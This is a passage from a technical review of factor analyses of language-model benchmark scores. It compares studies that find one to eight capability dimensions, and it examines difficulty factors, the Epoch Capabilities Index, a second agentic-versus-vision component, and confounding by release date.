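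They centred the scores but did not standardise them, so benchmarks with a wider spread of scores had much more influence. Scores on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage, ran from 27% to 89%, while TruthfulQA scores ran only from 32% to 60%. TruthfulQA is also an exception to the rule that larger models do better. In the Pythia family, its score fell from 48% to 33% as the models grew from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. An efficiency multiplier makes no sense on a benchmark where extra compute lowers the score, but TruthfulQA barely affects the 80% figure because its scores vary so little.

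### Eight factors, one factor, and a figure of 95%

Maimon and colleagues report the most dimensions. They tested 60 instruction-tuned models from 24 families on 44 tasks, and estimated the loadings by principal axis factoring, a method of factor analysis. Combining the eigenvalue rule with the 85% threshold, they kept eight factors:

- general language understanding
- fine-grained entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and bias
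- long-document comprehension
- truthful instruction following
- specialist knowledge, such as medicine and law
- social and ethical judgement
- precision and faithfulness to a source
- graduate-level reasoning.

They present eight factors as a useful level of detail for these tasks, not as the one correct number. Some skills merged or disappeared with six or seven factors, while going to nine or ten added redundant factors and rotated the original eight by at most 26 degrees. Leaving out 30% of the models at random moved the factors by less than 14 degrees, so they probably do not depend on two or three unusual models, unlike Burnell and colleagues' reasoning factor. This is an easier test than a fresh sample would be, however, because each reduced sample still contained 70% of the original models.

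Some of the eight factors are weak. The highest loading listed for social and ethical judgement is 0.38, so that factor explains at most 14% of the variance of any task. The eigenvalue rule is also very lenient for a table of this shape. Random-matrix theory predicts that about 18 of the 44 eigenvalues would exceed 1 even if all the scores were random numbers. Real scores contain much less noise, so all eight factors could be genuine, but passing this rule is little evidence for the smaller ones.

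The eight factors also did not track human preferences better than a simple average did. Maimon and colleagues compared them with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. For the 13 models with both kinds of data, the average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the ratings, while a plain average of task scores reached about 0.86. They point out that a narrow group of tasks produces most of the correlation for the plain average.

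A larger and more recent sample gave one factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, collected scores for 156 models on 10 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models. They also used principal axis factoring, but chose the number of factors by parallel analysis. The single factor they kept accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. On average, then, a quarter of a benchmark's variance lies outside the factor. This corresponds to a standard deviation half as large as the benchmark's total standard deviation, so models with the same general score can still differ considerably on a benchmark.

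In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) tested 10 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The first component accounted for 95% of the variance, the highest share among these studies, and was the only one to pass parallel analysis. They conclude that the tasks mostly separate stronger models from weaker ones and measure few distinct cybersecurity skills.

Their 95% figure may instead mean that the same tasks are hard for all the models. They describe a table with a row for each task and a column for each model, and they standardise the columns. If that description is literal, the models are the variables, and standardising removes each model's average score. A weak model would then correlate perfectly with a strong one if it always scored 40 points lower, and the component would measure how hard the tasks are.

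Another of their results fits this reading better. In two pairs of tasks with nearly the same content, the ten models ranked quite differently on one task than on the other, with rank correlations (Kendall's τ) of only 0.29 and 0.24. If the tasks were the variables, a component explaining 95% of the variance would leave about 1.1 of the 23 units unexplained. But if scores are roughly normal, those two pairs alone would account for at least 1.2 units of unexplained variance.

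Berriche and colleagues also give reason to doubt that all benchmark-specific variance is skill. One benchmark stopped recording a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, so the recording ended before its answer, and its score rose by 86 percentage points when they fixed the problem. This fault alone could make a newer recipe that reasons before answering look far less efficient than an older one on this benchmark, even if it showed a gain on the others.

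### Why the count runs from one to eight

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Rule for the number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29, base and tuned | 27 | Factor analysis, correlated factors | Hull method | 3 factors, 82% |
| Ilić (2023) | 1,232 | Open LLM Leaderboard | Factor analysis | – | 1 factor, 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12, nine of them from MMLU | Bifactor model | Parallel analysis, then fit | 1 general factor, 66%, and 1 narrower factor |
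| Ruan and colleagues | 77, base | 8 | Components, unstandardised | Accuracy of predictions | 3 components, 97%; first about 80% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60, tuned | 44 | Principal axis factoring | Eigenvalue above 1 and 85% threshold | 8 factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Principal axis factoring | Parallel analysis | 1 factor, 75% |
| Berriche and colleagues | 10 | 23, cybersecurity | Components | Parallel analysis | 1 component, 95% |

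Part of the disagreement is only a matter of presentation. Burnell and colleagues' largest factor has 33% of the variance and Ilić and Gignac's has 66%, but the first figure describes a rotated solution, which hides the size of a general factor. The average correlation allows a fairer comparison. The first component's share cannot be smaller than that of a sum with equal weights, which for p standardised benchmarks with an average correlation of r is

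(1 + (p − 1)r) / p.

Burnell and colleagues had 27 tasks with an average correlation of 0.56, so the first principal component explains at least 58% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had 12 tests with an average correlation of 0.73, which puts the share at 75% or more. Haznitrama and colleagues found a factor that explains 75% of the variance, and the first component must explain at least as much. The first component is therefore dominant in all three studies, including the one that found three factors. The studies differ mainly in how they treat the remaining variance.

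The rules for deciding how many factors to keep disagree widely beyond the first. Parallel analysis gave one factor or component in all three studies that used it, while the eigenvalue rule gave eight. Ruan and colleagues kept three components because three gave the most reliable predictions of performance on other tasks. A component can be useful for prediction even if it is too small for parallel analysis to detect. In Ilić and Gignac's data, one factor passed parallel analysis but did not reproduce the correlations. A result of "one factor" from parallel analysis therefore means that only one factor was clearly larger than chance would produce.

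Principal components and factors also aren't interchangeable beyond the first. When Maimon and colleagues repeated their analysis with principal components, the congruence coefficients between matching dimensions ranged from 0.29 to 0.93, where 1 means identical loadings. Several components each loaded mainly on a single task, so counting them as skills would mean counting individual benchmarks.

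The choice of tests limits how many factors an analysis can find. Analysts usually want at least three tests for each factor, so ten benchmarks could not have yielded eight usable factors. Maimon and colleagues included tests of bias, ethics and summarisation, whereas Haznitrama and colleagues chose ten standard measures of general capability. Haznitrama's team also gave ten models an image version of Raven's matrices, a test of abstract pattern recognition. Scores on it correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Ten models is a tiny sample, but a leaderboard with several such tests might well have had a second factor.

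The choice of models matters as much. Eight of the 29 models that Burnell and colleagues analysed were instruction-tuned. Tuning was associated with better reasoning and worse language modelling, so mixing tuned and base models helped to separate those two factors. Ruan and colleagues analysed the two kinds separately, and Maimon and colleagues included only tuned models, which removes most of this contrast.

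ADeLe is a method for rating how much of each ability a test question demands. Its developers offer a more general explanation on their technical blog, arguing that the counts conflict because the samples of models and tests do not meet the conditions of factor analysis. The studies above support this. Factor analysis works best with many independent models, but Burnell and colleagues had barely more models than tasks, and Ilić and Gignac discarded 85% of the models they downloaded, mostly because they were near-copies. It also needs a broad selection of tests, but nine of Ilić and Gignac's twelve came from one examination.

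This argument is a good reason not to generalize any of the counts to all language models. However, Ilić and Gignac obtained very similar results when they repeated their analysis on less strictly filtered samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models, so near-copies did not create their general factor. A first component with more than half of the variance also appears in samples that differ in almost every other respect. Its size could still come from something these samples share, such as a wide range of model sizes and release dates.

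### Factors that reflect difficulty

Factor analysis also assumes that scores depend linearly on the factors. A benchmark breaks this assumption when many models score at chance level or close to 100%, because it cannot distinguish between them. If a table mixes easy and hard benchmarks, these floors and ceilings can produce a second factor, which psychologists call a difficulty factor, even if the benchmarks all measure the same skill.

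Suppose nine models differ in a single ability that fully determines their scores. Scores on an easy benchmark reach their ceiling at an ability of 5, and scores on a hard one start to rise only once ability exceeds 5.

| Ability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmark | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hard benchmark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |

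The easy and hard benchmarks correlate at only 0.59. With three of each, the first two eigenvalues are 4.76 and 1.24, so the two components account for 79% and 21% of the variance. The eigenvalue rule keeps both. Parallel analysis would too if the table had hundreds of models with the same spread of ability. If the easy benchmarks tested reading and the hard ones mathematics, an analyst would naturally report separate reading and mathematics skills.

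Plotting the second component against the first can reveal the mistake. The second component is the easy score minus the hard score, so it is lowest for the weakest and strongest models and highest for those in the middle, and the plot forms an arch. Two separate skills would not normally produce an arch, though they might if developers had improved them at different times.

Real leaderboards have pronounced floors and ceilings. Ruan and colleagues show that large models quickly saturate HellaSwag and Winogrande (a test of resolving ambiguous references), while weak models score around chance on MMLU and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Chance on MMLU is 25%, because each question has four options.

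| | Pythia, 70 million to 12 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 billion to 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in training compute | about 170 times | about 9 times |
| HellaSwag | 27% to 70% | 82% to 88% |
| MMLU | 25% to 26% | 66% to 79% |

Nearly all the score differences among small models appear on HellaSwag, while more of the differences among large models appear on MMLU. Researchers who pool both groups in one analysis could mistake this pattern for two skills that respond to compute at different rates.

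Ilić and Gignac's second factor may be partly a difficulty factor. All six tests that load on it have median scores above 50%, while the five mathematics tests, which do not load on it, have medians between 9% and 38%. Scores on the second factor also rise steeply with model size up to about 10 to 15 billion parameters, then fluctuate and fall slightly before leveling off. A difficulty factor would follow a similar curve. HellaSwag is an exception because it has the highest median, 82%, but does not load on the second factor, although the factor model includes an extra correlation between HellaSwag and Winogrande. The data could also reflect a real difference between knowledge and mathematics, since the knowledge tests were easier.

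Burnell and colleagues' reasoning factor has a similar weakness. On this factor, 23 of the 29 models cluster just below the average and two are far above it. The factor may therefore mark the point at which models began to score above the floor on a group of hard tasks. If so, a broader sample with more models in the middle might show scores on those tasks rising along with comprehension.

A difficulty factor does not require a second efficiency multiplier, because with only one ability, the multiplier is the same on every benchmark where both recipes score between the floor and the ceiling. Counting the factor as a skill would therefore overstate the number of multipliers needed to describe progress.

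### Overlapping benchmarks and missing compute

These studies give good evidence that benchmarks overlap. Maimon and colleagues estimated a model's scores on all 44 tasks from its results on 12 of them. When they tested this on 20 models, leaving out each in turn, the mean squared error was 0.095, or a typical error of about 0.3 standard deviations on standardised scores. Someone who needs only a broad comparison of models could run the smaller set and save most of the cost of testing.

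However, an error of 0.3 standard deviations is large compared with an efficiency gain. In the two-skill example with a 97% component, it would correspond to a factor of about 2.3 in compute on benchmark B, where the new recipe's gain was a factor of 2.2. A benchmark can therefore be redundant for ranking models but still be needed to measure what a particular recipe improves.

Factor analysis of a leaderboard also cannot identify what causes the correlations. A single underlying ability would produce a general factor, but a general factor would also appear if developers with more compute tended to have better data and more thorough tuning, even if compute, data and tuning each improved different skills. Distinguishing between such causes requires information that a score table does not contain, such as release dates (to remove the trend over time) or the base model from which each entry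 derives.

None of the seven analyses includes training compute as a variable. Burnell and colleagues, Ilić, and Ilić and Gignac correlated their factors with parameter count afterwards, but parameter count is a poor substitute for compute because developers train models of the same size on very different amounts of text. In Ruan and colleagues' data, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters used three times as much training compute as Falcon with 40 billion. A model may have a high general score because its recipe is efficient or because it was trained with a great deal of compute, and we can't tell which from the score. Ruan and colleagues do relate their components to compute, separately for each model family, but only after extracting them.

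Burnell and colleagues list InstructGPT models alongside GPT-3 models with the same number of parameters and training tokens, so their factor scores allow one rough comparison at equal compute. Each cell below gives the GPT-3 model's factor score, then its InstructGPT counterpart's. For the largest InstructGPT model, the score is for the later version.

| Parameters | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
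|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | −2.22, −2.02 | −0.51, −4.00 | −0.57, −0.54 |
| 6.7 billion | −1.38, −1.20 | −0.14, −1.65 | −0.57, −0.58 |
| 13 billion | −0.34, −0.19 | 0.10, −0.99 | −0.44, −0.49 |
| 175 billion | 0.69, 1.21 | 0.13, 0.47 | −0.02, 3.58 |

The number of training tokens is constant here, so compute is proportional to the number of parameters. At 13 billion parameters, the InstructGPT recipe raised the comprehension score from −0.34 to −0.19. Interpolation on a logarithmic scale between the GPT-3 models of 13 and 175 billion parameters suggests that GPT-3 would have needed about 1.5 times the compute to match this. In language modelling, the same InstructGPT model scored below the smallest GPT-3 model, which has 2.7 billion parameters, so its compute multiplier is less than 2.7/13, or about 0.2. Reasoning scores barely change with size or recipe at the three smaller sizes, so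 no multiplier can be calculated for them.

The difference between 1.5 and less than 0.2 is probably too large to be measurement error alone, because language modelling fell at all three of the smaller sizes. But it comes from one developer's early models, and from a kind of training that deliberately moves a model away from predicting ordinary text. It shows that one recipe can have very different multipliers on two factors from a public leaderboard, but not that improvements in pre-training usually do.

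## Frontier models: one index, a second component and a four-skill model

Most models in the leaderboard studies were open models or are now several years old. The most capable models, called frontier models, are harder to analyse in this way because developers and testers run them on different benchmarks, and a benchmark often stops separating the best models within a year or two. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, therefore uses whatever scores exist to estimate a single capability number for each model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

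### How the index joins benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b))).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The curve is S-shaped, flat near 0% and 100% and steepest at 50%, where capability equals difficulty. The logit of the score is α_b(C_m − D_b), so this is the one-skill case of the equations for efficiency multipliers. The slope is the loading.

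WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes.

| ECI of the model | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

The last row applies the formula to Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At that level, ARC-AGI hardly distinguishes between models, but scores on WeirdML can still rise somewhat.

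These curves make it possible to compare benchmarks that have no model in common. Suppose three benchmarks all have a slope of 0.1. An older model scores 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the middle one. Its capability is therefore 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the middle one's, so the middle benchmark is 20 points harder. A newer model scores 73% on the middle benchmark and 27% on the hard one, so the hard one is another 20 points harder. The older model's capability is therefore 30 points below the hard benchmark's difficulty, which gives it an expected score of about 5% there, although nobody has run it on that benchmark.

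Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, and so does stretching the whole scale if the slopes shrink to match. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scores of two models by convention, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit does not use release dates or training compute.

The original fit in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero, adjusts for known errors in the questions, and takes each model's best result across settings such as reasoning effort. It requires at least four scores per model. Epoch AI has also switched to a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible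 values for each capability, to get better-justified uncertainty estimates (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

### How well one number predicts scores

In the original fit, the curves accounted for an average of 71% of the variance in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% for those with more than 40. These percentages somewhat overstate how well the curves would predict new scores, because they were calculated on the same scores used in the fit, with only about five scores for each estimated quantity. Even at 81%, the typical error is 0.44 standard deviations.

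*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also compared its capability number with a measurement that was not used in the fit. METR, a research organisation, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes in half of its attempts. The capability number accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%. The single number is therefore a better summary than a typical benchmark, though it agrees with the time horizon partly because both rise over time.

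Some of the remaining errors are systematic. For instance, Claude's better-than-predicted coding results came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs to fix in real software. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same strength using separate indexes for software and mathematics. In most generations, Claude models have had a higher index for software than their general index. Their mathematics index has been lower than the general one, but the gap may be narrowing, since the two were within one point of each other for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

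These subject indexes cannot show whether progress is faster in mathematics or in software. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the calculation keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates only the models' capabilities. If mathematics scores climb quickly as general capability rises, the general fit gives the mathematics benchmarks steep slopes, and the quick climb in scores then becomes an ordinary rise in the mathematics index. A mathematics index of 160 beside a general index of 155 means that a model is strong in mathematics compared with other models. Similar growth in two subject indexes is therefore no evidence that efficiency multipliers are similar in the two subjects.

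### A second component, with Claude at one end

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index, using benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The method needs a complete table, so Epoch AI converted the scores to logits and filled each gap with the average score of the five most similar models, weighted by similarity.

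The first component accounted for about half the variance. Twelve benchmarks made up 80% of its squared weights, all with positive and fairly even weights, from 0.19 to 0.30. In a parallel analysis, the second component was borderline and the rest were no larger than noise would produce. Seven benchmarks made up over 80% of the second component's squared weights.

| Benchmark | Content | Weight in second component |
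|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work with software tools | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer through its screen | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer through its screen | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a computer game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

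The second component contrasts agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, with vision and mathematics tasks. Of the benchmarks that dominate it, only FrontierMath Tier 4 is also among the twelve that dominate the first, general component. The general component in these data therefore describes question answering, mathematics and programming better than it describes computer use or vision.

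The five models with the highest scores on the second component are all Claude models, and the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI. Epoch AI attributes this to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. But floor and ceiling effects in the benchmarks could produce much the same ranking even if models differed in only one skill. On the raw capability scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the OpenAI models at the bottom are either weak (GPT-4o-mini at 1.66 and GPT-4o at 1.77) or strong (o4-mini at 2.47 and GPT-5 at 2.65). The paper lists a capability for four of the five Claude models, and all four fall between these two groups, from 1.81 to 2.26. A difficulty factor typically produces this kind of arch, with middling models at one end of the component and both weak and strong models at the other.

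Even so, the difference between developers is probably real. OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-4.5 also lie in the middle range, at 2.16 and 2.09, but are not among the top five. More importantly, Claude's strength in software appears in the errors of the ECI, whose S-curves already allow for floors and ceilings.

### Correlations between pairs of benchmarks

Epoch AI also publishes rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models and so do not depend on the shape of any curve. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation is 0.73. It is 0.79 for pairs in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The values were unchanged in November 2026, and an earlier set of 15 benchmarks in Epoch AI's newsletter had the same medians within and between categories.

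If the average correlation is also close to 0.73, the first component of these 17 benchmarks should account for at least (1 + 16 × 0.73)/17, or 75%, of the variance in ranks, well above the half found in the component analysis. One likely reason is that each pair of benchmarks had to share at least five models, which excludes rarely used tests. Another is that some benchmarks cover models released years apart. METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other tests.

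With only five shared models, even a rank correlation of 0.9 is also not significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test. The medians are more reliable than any single pair's correlation, but the difference between 0.79 and 0.68 is too small to establish how separate the categories are.

### What gaps in the table do to the number of dimensions

Filling in missing scores can strengthen or weaken a general component. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.70 and a random half of the models have no score on one of them. If an analyst fills each gap with the score predicted from the other benchmark, the correlation rises to 0.81, because the filled-in scores lie exactly on a line. If the analyst fills each gap with the incomplete benchmark's average score, the correlation falls to 0.49.

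Nearest-neighbour filling can make the general trend look stronger or weaker than it is. Filled scores follow the trend too closely when a model has close matches and drift towards an average when it does not. The method can also exaggerate a smaller dimension. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, each gap will receive a typical Claude score, and the family will look more uniform than it is. A parallel analysis would account for these effects only if its random tables had the same gaps, filled in the same way. That could determine whether a borderline second component passes.

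The ECI fits only the scores that exist, so it does not need to fill gaps, but missing scores still limit what it can detect. In the example with three benchmarks, the hard benchmark might require a skill that the easy one does not, and the scores would not show this because no model was tested on both. The two capabilities and three difficulties make five unknowns. Once one is fixed as the zero point, the four scores determine the other four exactly, which leaves no data to test the assumption of a single skill. Real tables have more overlap, but few models have been tested on both old and new benchmarks.

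Selective testing can hide dimensions too. Suppose a model performs at 160 on coding and 150 on everything else, and its developer publishes only coding results. A single index would put the model at 160 and fit every published score perfectly. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick scores, and reduces the problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. But external leaderboards often run models with different prompts and supporting software. When scores from several sources are combined, these differences can look like an additional skill if they favour some developers' models across several benchmarks.

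### A model with four skills

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, had placed people on the single scale alongside language models, and wanted more axes to show that models do not exceed experts in every respect. Its September 2026 statistical model estimates four skills for each test-taker. For each benchmark, it multiplies each skill by a positive loading, adds the results, and subtracts a difficulty. An S-curve that starts at the guessing rate then converts the total into a score. Because the skills are added, a strong one can make up for a weak one. The Lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but its fit did not converge.

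The Lab named the skills after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each.

| Skill | Defining benchmarks | Frontier models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Biology and chemistry question sets, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
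| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other older tests | Not tested |

The Lab compared versions of the model by leave-one-out prediction, which estimates the probability of each score given all the others and sums the logarithms. On this total, the four-skill model scored about 1,000 higher than the one-dimensional model, with a standard error of 33, and about 190 higher than the three-skill model. Most of the improvement over one dimension therefore came from adding the second and third skills.

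Only 6% of the table has entries, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four skills. Without further assumptions, repeated runs settled on two different sets of axes. The Lab therefore required more expert groups of people to be at least as good as less expert ones on every skill. It also assumed that each new release in a family of models would probably improve on the last, by more if more time had passed. The first assumption alone still gave two sets of axes. With both assumptions, all ten runs of the four-skill model agreed on the axes. When the model had three skills and the same assumptions, ten runs settled on one set of axes and two on another.

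Even in the final version, four of the ten runs reached a second solution that fit the scores equally well. It put the human groups much lower on agentic capabilities and moved 18 older or small models on that axis, but left the frontier models where they were. The second solution therefore changes the comparison with people much more than the comparison among leading models.

The assumptions account for little of the gain in prediction. A four-skill model without them scored only about 107 below the final version. But they limit what one can learn about progress. The eight purest legacy benchmarks have no scores for models released after mid-2024, so the positions of newer models on the legacy question-answering axis come mainly from the assumption that releases improve. Any apparent rate of progress on that axis would largely reflect this assumption. The missing scores may also be part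 of the reason legacy question answering forms a separate axis.

### How much of this comes from including people

Including human test-takers probably made the four-skill model look better, because their scores fit a single dimension badly. Average people score 77% on ARC-AGI and nearly 100% on VPCT, but 35% on MMLU. Skilled generalists score 22% on GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions on which guessing would score 25%. Many models show the reverse pattern. When the Lab built its single index, it left out eight benchmarks that people find easy, including ARC-AGI and VPCT, which help to define fluid intelligence. It put them back for the comparison with the four-skill model.

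However, human scores can hardly account for the whole gain directly, because the Lab lists only 52 of them. For these scores alone to produce a gain of 1,000, the four skills would have to raise the probability density of each one by a factor of about 200 million, on average. Human scores could also have an indirect effect. Those that don't fit a single scale raise the estimated noise on their benchmarks, which makes the predictions for language models worse too. All the versions that the Lab compares include people, but fitting one and four skills to language models alone would show how much of the gain remains.

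Some of the gain may also come from near-duplicate benchmarks and models in the table. The biology and chemistry questions of GPQA Diamond appear as separate benchmarks beside the full set, so a model's score on either subset partly determines its score on the full set. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns of a related problem with the single index, where splitting a benchmark in two effectively doubles its weight. The Lab also treats each reasoning setting of a model as a separate model, so the scores used to predict a missing score often include results from nearly the same model.

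Nevertheless, the four-skill model and the component analysis, which included no people, both separate agentic tasks from vision puzzles and advanced mathematics. The evidence for that contrast among frontier models is therefore better than the evidence for exactly four skills.

### A scale without a natural unit

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) objects that these intervals come from the logistic curve Epoch AI chose. Suppose three models score 50%, 73% and 88% on a benchmark. The logistic curve spaces them equally. A straight line puts the first two 23 points apart and the last two only 15, so progress would appear to have slowed.

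Lewis points to a test in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* in which a logistic curve and a straight line with a floor and ceiling fitted the data almost equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868. He grants that the choice of curve changes the broad picture little. The ECI correlates at about 0.97 with the models' plain ranking, so most reasonable curves would produce similar graphs.

His more serious concern is that the ECI assumes every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape and differs only in position and slope. Without this assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models, and the distances between them are arbitrary. And if several hard benchmarks follow a different curve from the easy ones, a single-skill model will make the same kind of error on all of them, and an analyst could mistake that error for another skill.

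Lewis also argues that changes in the benchmarks may distort trends in the index. The ECI rose faster from 2024, about when models that reason at length before answering appeared, but many new benchmarks for reasoning, mathematics and coding also arrived around then. He estimates that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, so the general scale may have come to favour the strengths of newer models. He calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the acceleration could still be real if the fit accounted for the steeper slopes correctly.

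Stretching the scale unevenly does not change an efficiency multiplier obtained by matching two models, but it does affect estimates that assume capability rises by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in compute. Tilting the scale toward some skills is worse because it can change which models count as equal.

The ECI defines its unit by fixing the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at 20 points. These models are near opposite ends of the second component, so adding more agentic benchmarks would probably bring their estimated capabilities closer together. The index would still set them 20 points apart, so if the underlying gap between them shrank by 10%, every other gap that had stayed the same would appear 11% larger.

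## Why one factor dominates: release date, model size, base model or a common ability

The dominant component in most score tables could have several causes other than a general ability. Newer models beat older ones on most benchmarks, large models beat small ones, and versions of a strong base model beat versions of a weak one. Which cause is responsible matters for efficiency multipliers, because only some of them would keep future gains equal across benchmarks.

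### How a shared trend creates a correlation

Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, and separate teams work on mathematics and translation. Both scores rise by an average of 10 points per release, but each release scores 10 points above or below the trend.

| Release | Trend | Mathematics | Translation | Mathematics minus trend | Translation minus trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
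| 1 | 10 | 20 | 20 | +10 | +10 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 20 | −10 | −10 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 50 | +10 | +10 |
| 5 | 50 | 60 | 40 | +10 | −10 |
| 6 | 60 | 50 | 70 | −10 | +10 |
| 7 | 70 | 60 | 80 | −10 | +10 |
| 8 | 80 | 90 | 70 | +10 | −10 |

The two scores correlate at 0.84, so the first component accounts for 92% of the variance. The last two columns correlate at 0. Relative to other models of its date, a model that is unusually good at mathematics is no more likely to be unusually good at translation. Subtracting the trend lowers the first component's share to 50%, the lowest possible value for two benchmarks. With five unrelated skills of this kind, the share would be 87% before the subtraction and 20% after it.

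One can also do this calculation from the correlations alone. If scores x and y correlate with release date t, their correlation after the removal of a linear trend is

(r_xy − r_xt r_yt) / √((1 − r_xt²)(1 − r_yt²)).

In the example, date accounts for 84% of the variance in each score, so r_xt r_yt is 0.84 and the numerator is zero.

### Removing the time trend from real scores

Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the scores are missing, so the main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on all of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming problems) and GPQA Diamond. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Release date alone accounted for 47% (GSM8K) to 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in each benchmark. After Krakauer subtracted a linear trend over time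 from every benchmark, the first component still accounted for 77%, and all ten pairwise correlations stayed positive, with a mean of 0.71. Without GPQA Diamond, 22 models had complete scores, and subtracting the trend lowered the first component's share from 93% to 81%.

Release date therefore can't be the only common cause. If it were, no two of the five benchmarks could correlate above 0.72, and the first component could account for at most 78% of the variance before any adjustment.

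The fall from 90% to 77% is also consistent with a single ability. Suppose all five benchmarks measure one ability with some noise, their scores correlate at 0.875, and date accounts for 60% of the variance in each. The first component's share is then 90%. By the formula above, removing date lowers the correlations to (0.875 − 0.60)/0.40 = 0.69 and the share to 75%. The share falls because some of the differences in this ability reflect real progress over time, which the adjustment removes along with everything else that changes with date.

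*One Capability or Many?* repeats the adjustment on newer models, using 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations from July 2026 (a configuration is one model at one reasoning setting). Release date accounted for about half the variance in the first factor's scores. Removing a linear trend in release date lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the true drop may be zero. With one row for each of the 89 base models, the share fell by 24.1 points from 90.2%.

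The general factor's share of common variance is probably higher than 74.5%. That figure comes from a maximum-likelihood solution, whose first axis may not point in the direction with the most common variance. The largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 9.53, and variance specific to single benchmarks can account for at most 1 of that. The three factors together account for 10.45 units of common variance. If the factor model fits, its largest dimension must therefore account for at least 8.53/10.45, or 82%, of the common variance. Some of the measured drop may therefore come from a change in the axes.

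For 58 models with known training compute, adjusting for release date alone lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. The paper suggests that date and compute are strongly correlated because later models are also larger. That would explain why compute adds little to the adjustment, but not why the drop gets smaller. The share is a ratio, so it can rise if an adjustment shrinks the smaller factors more than the first. The result is therefore weak evidence that compute matters less than date.

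Release date can also distort a table of benchmark scores through its missing entries. The LessWrong forum post *a fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks* describes a first attempt to group Epoch AI's benchmarks by content, which instead grouped them by release date because benchmarks of the same age tend to have scores for the same models.

### Did the general factor weaken in 2024?

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose while developers were all training larger models on more data, then fell as they specialised in reasoning, tools or code. The evidence includes separate component analyses of four periods, using MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval.

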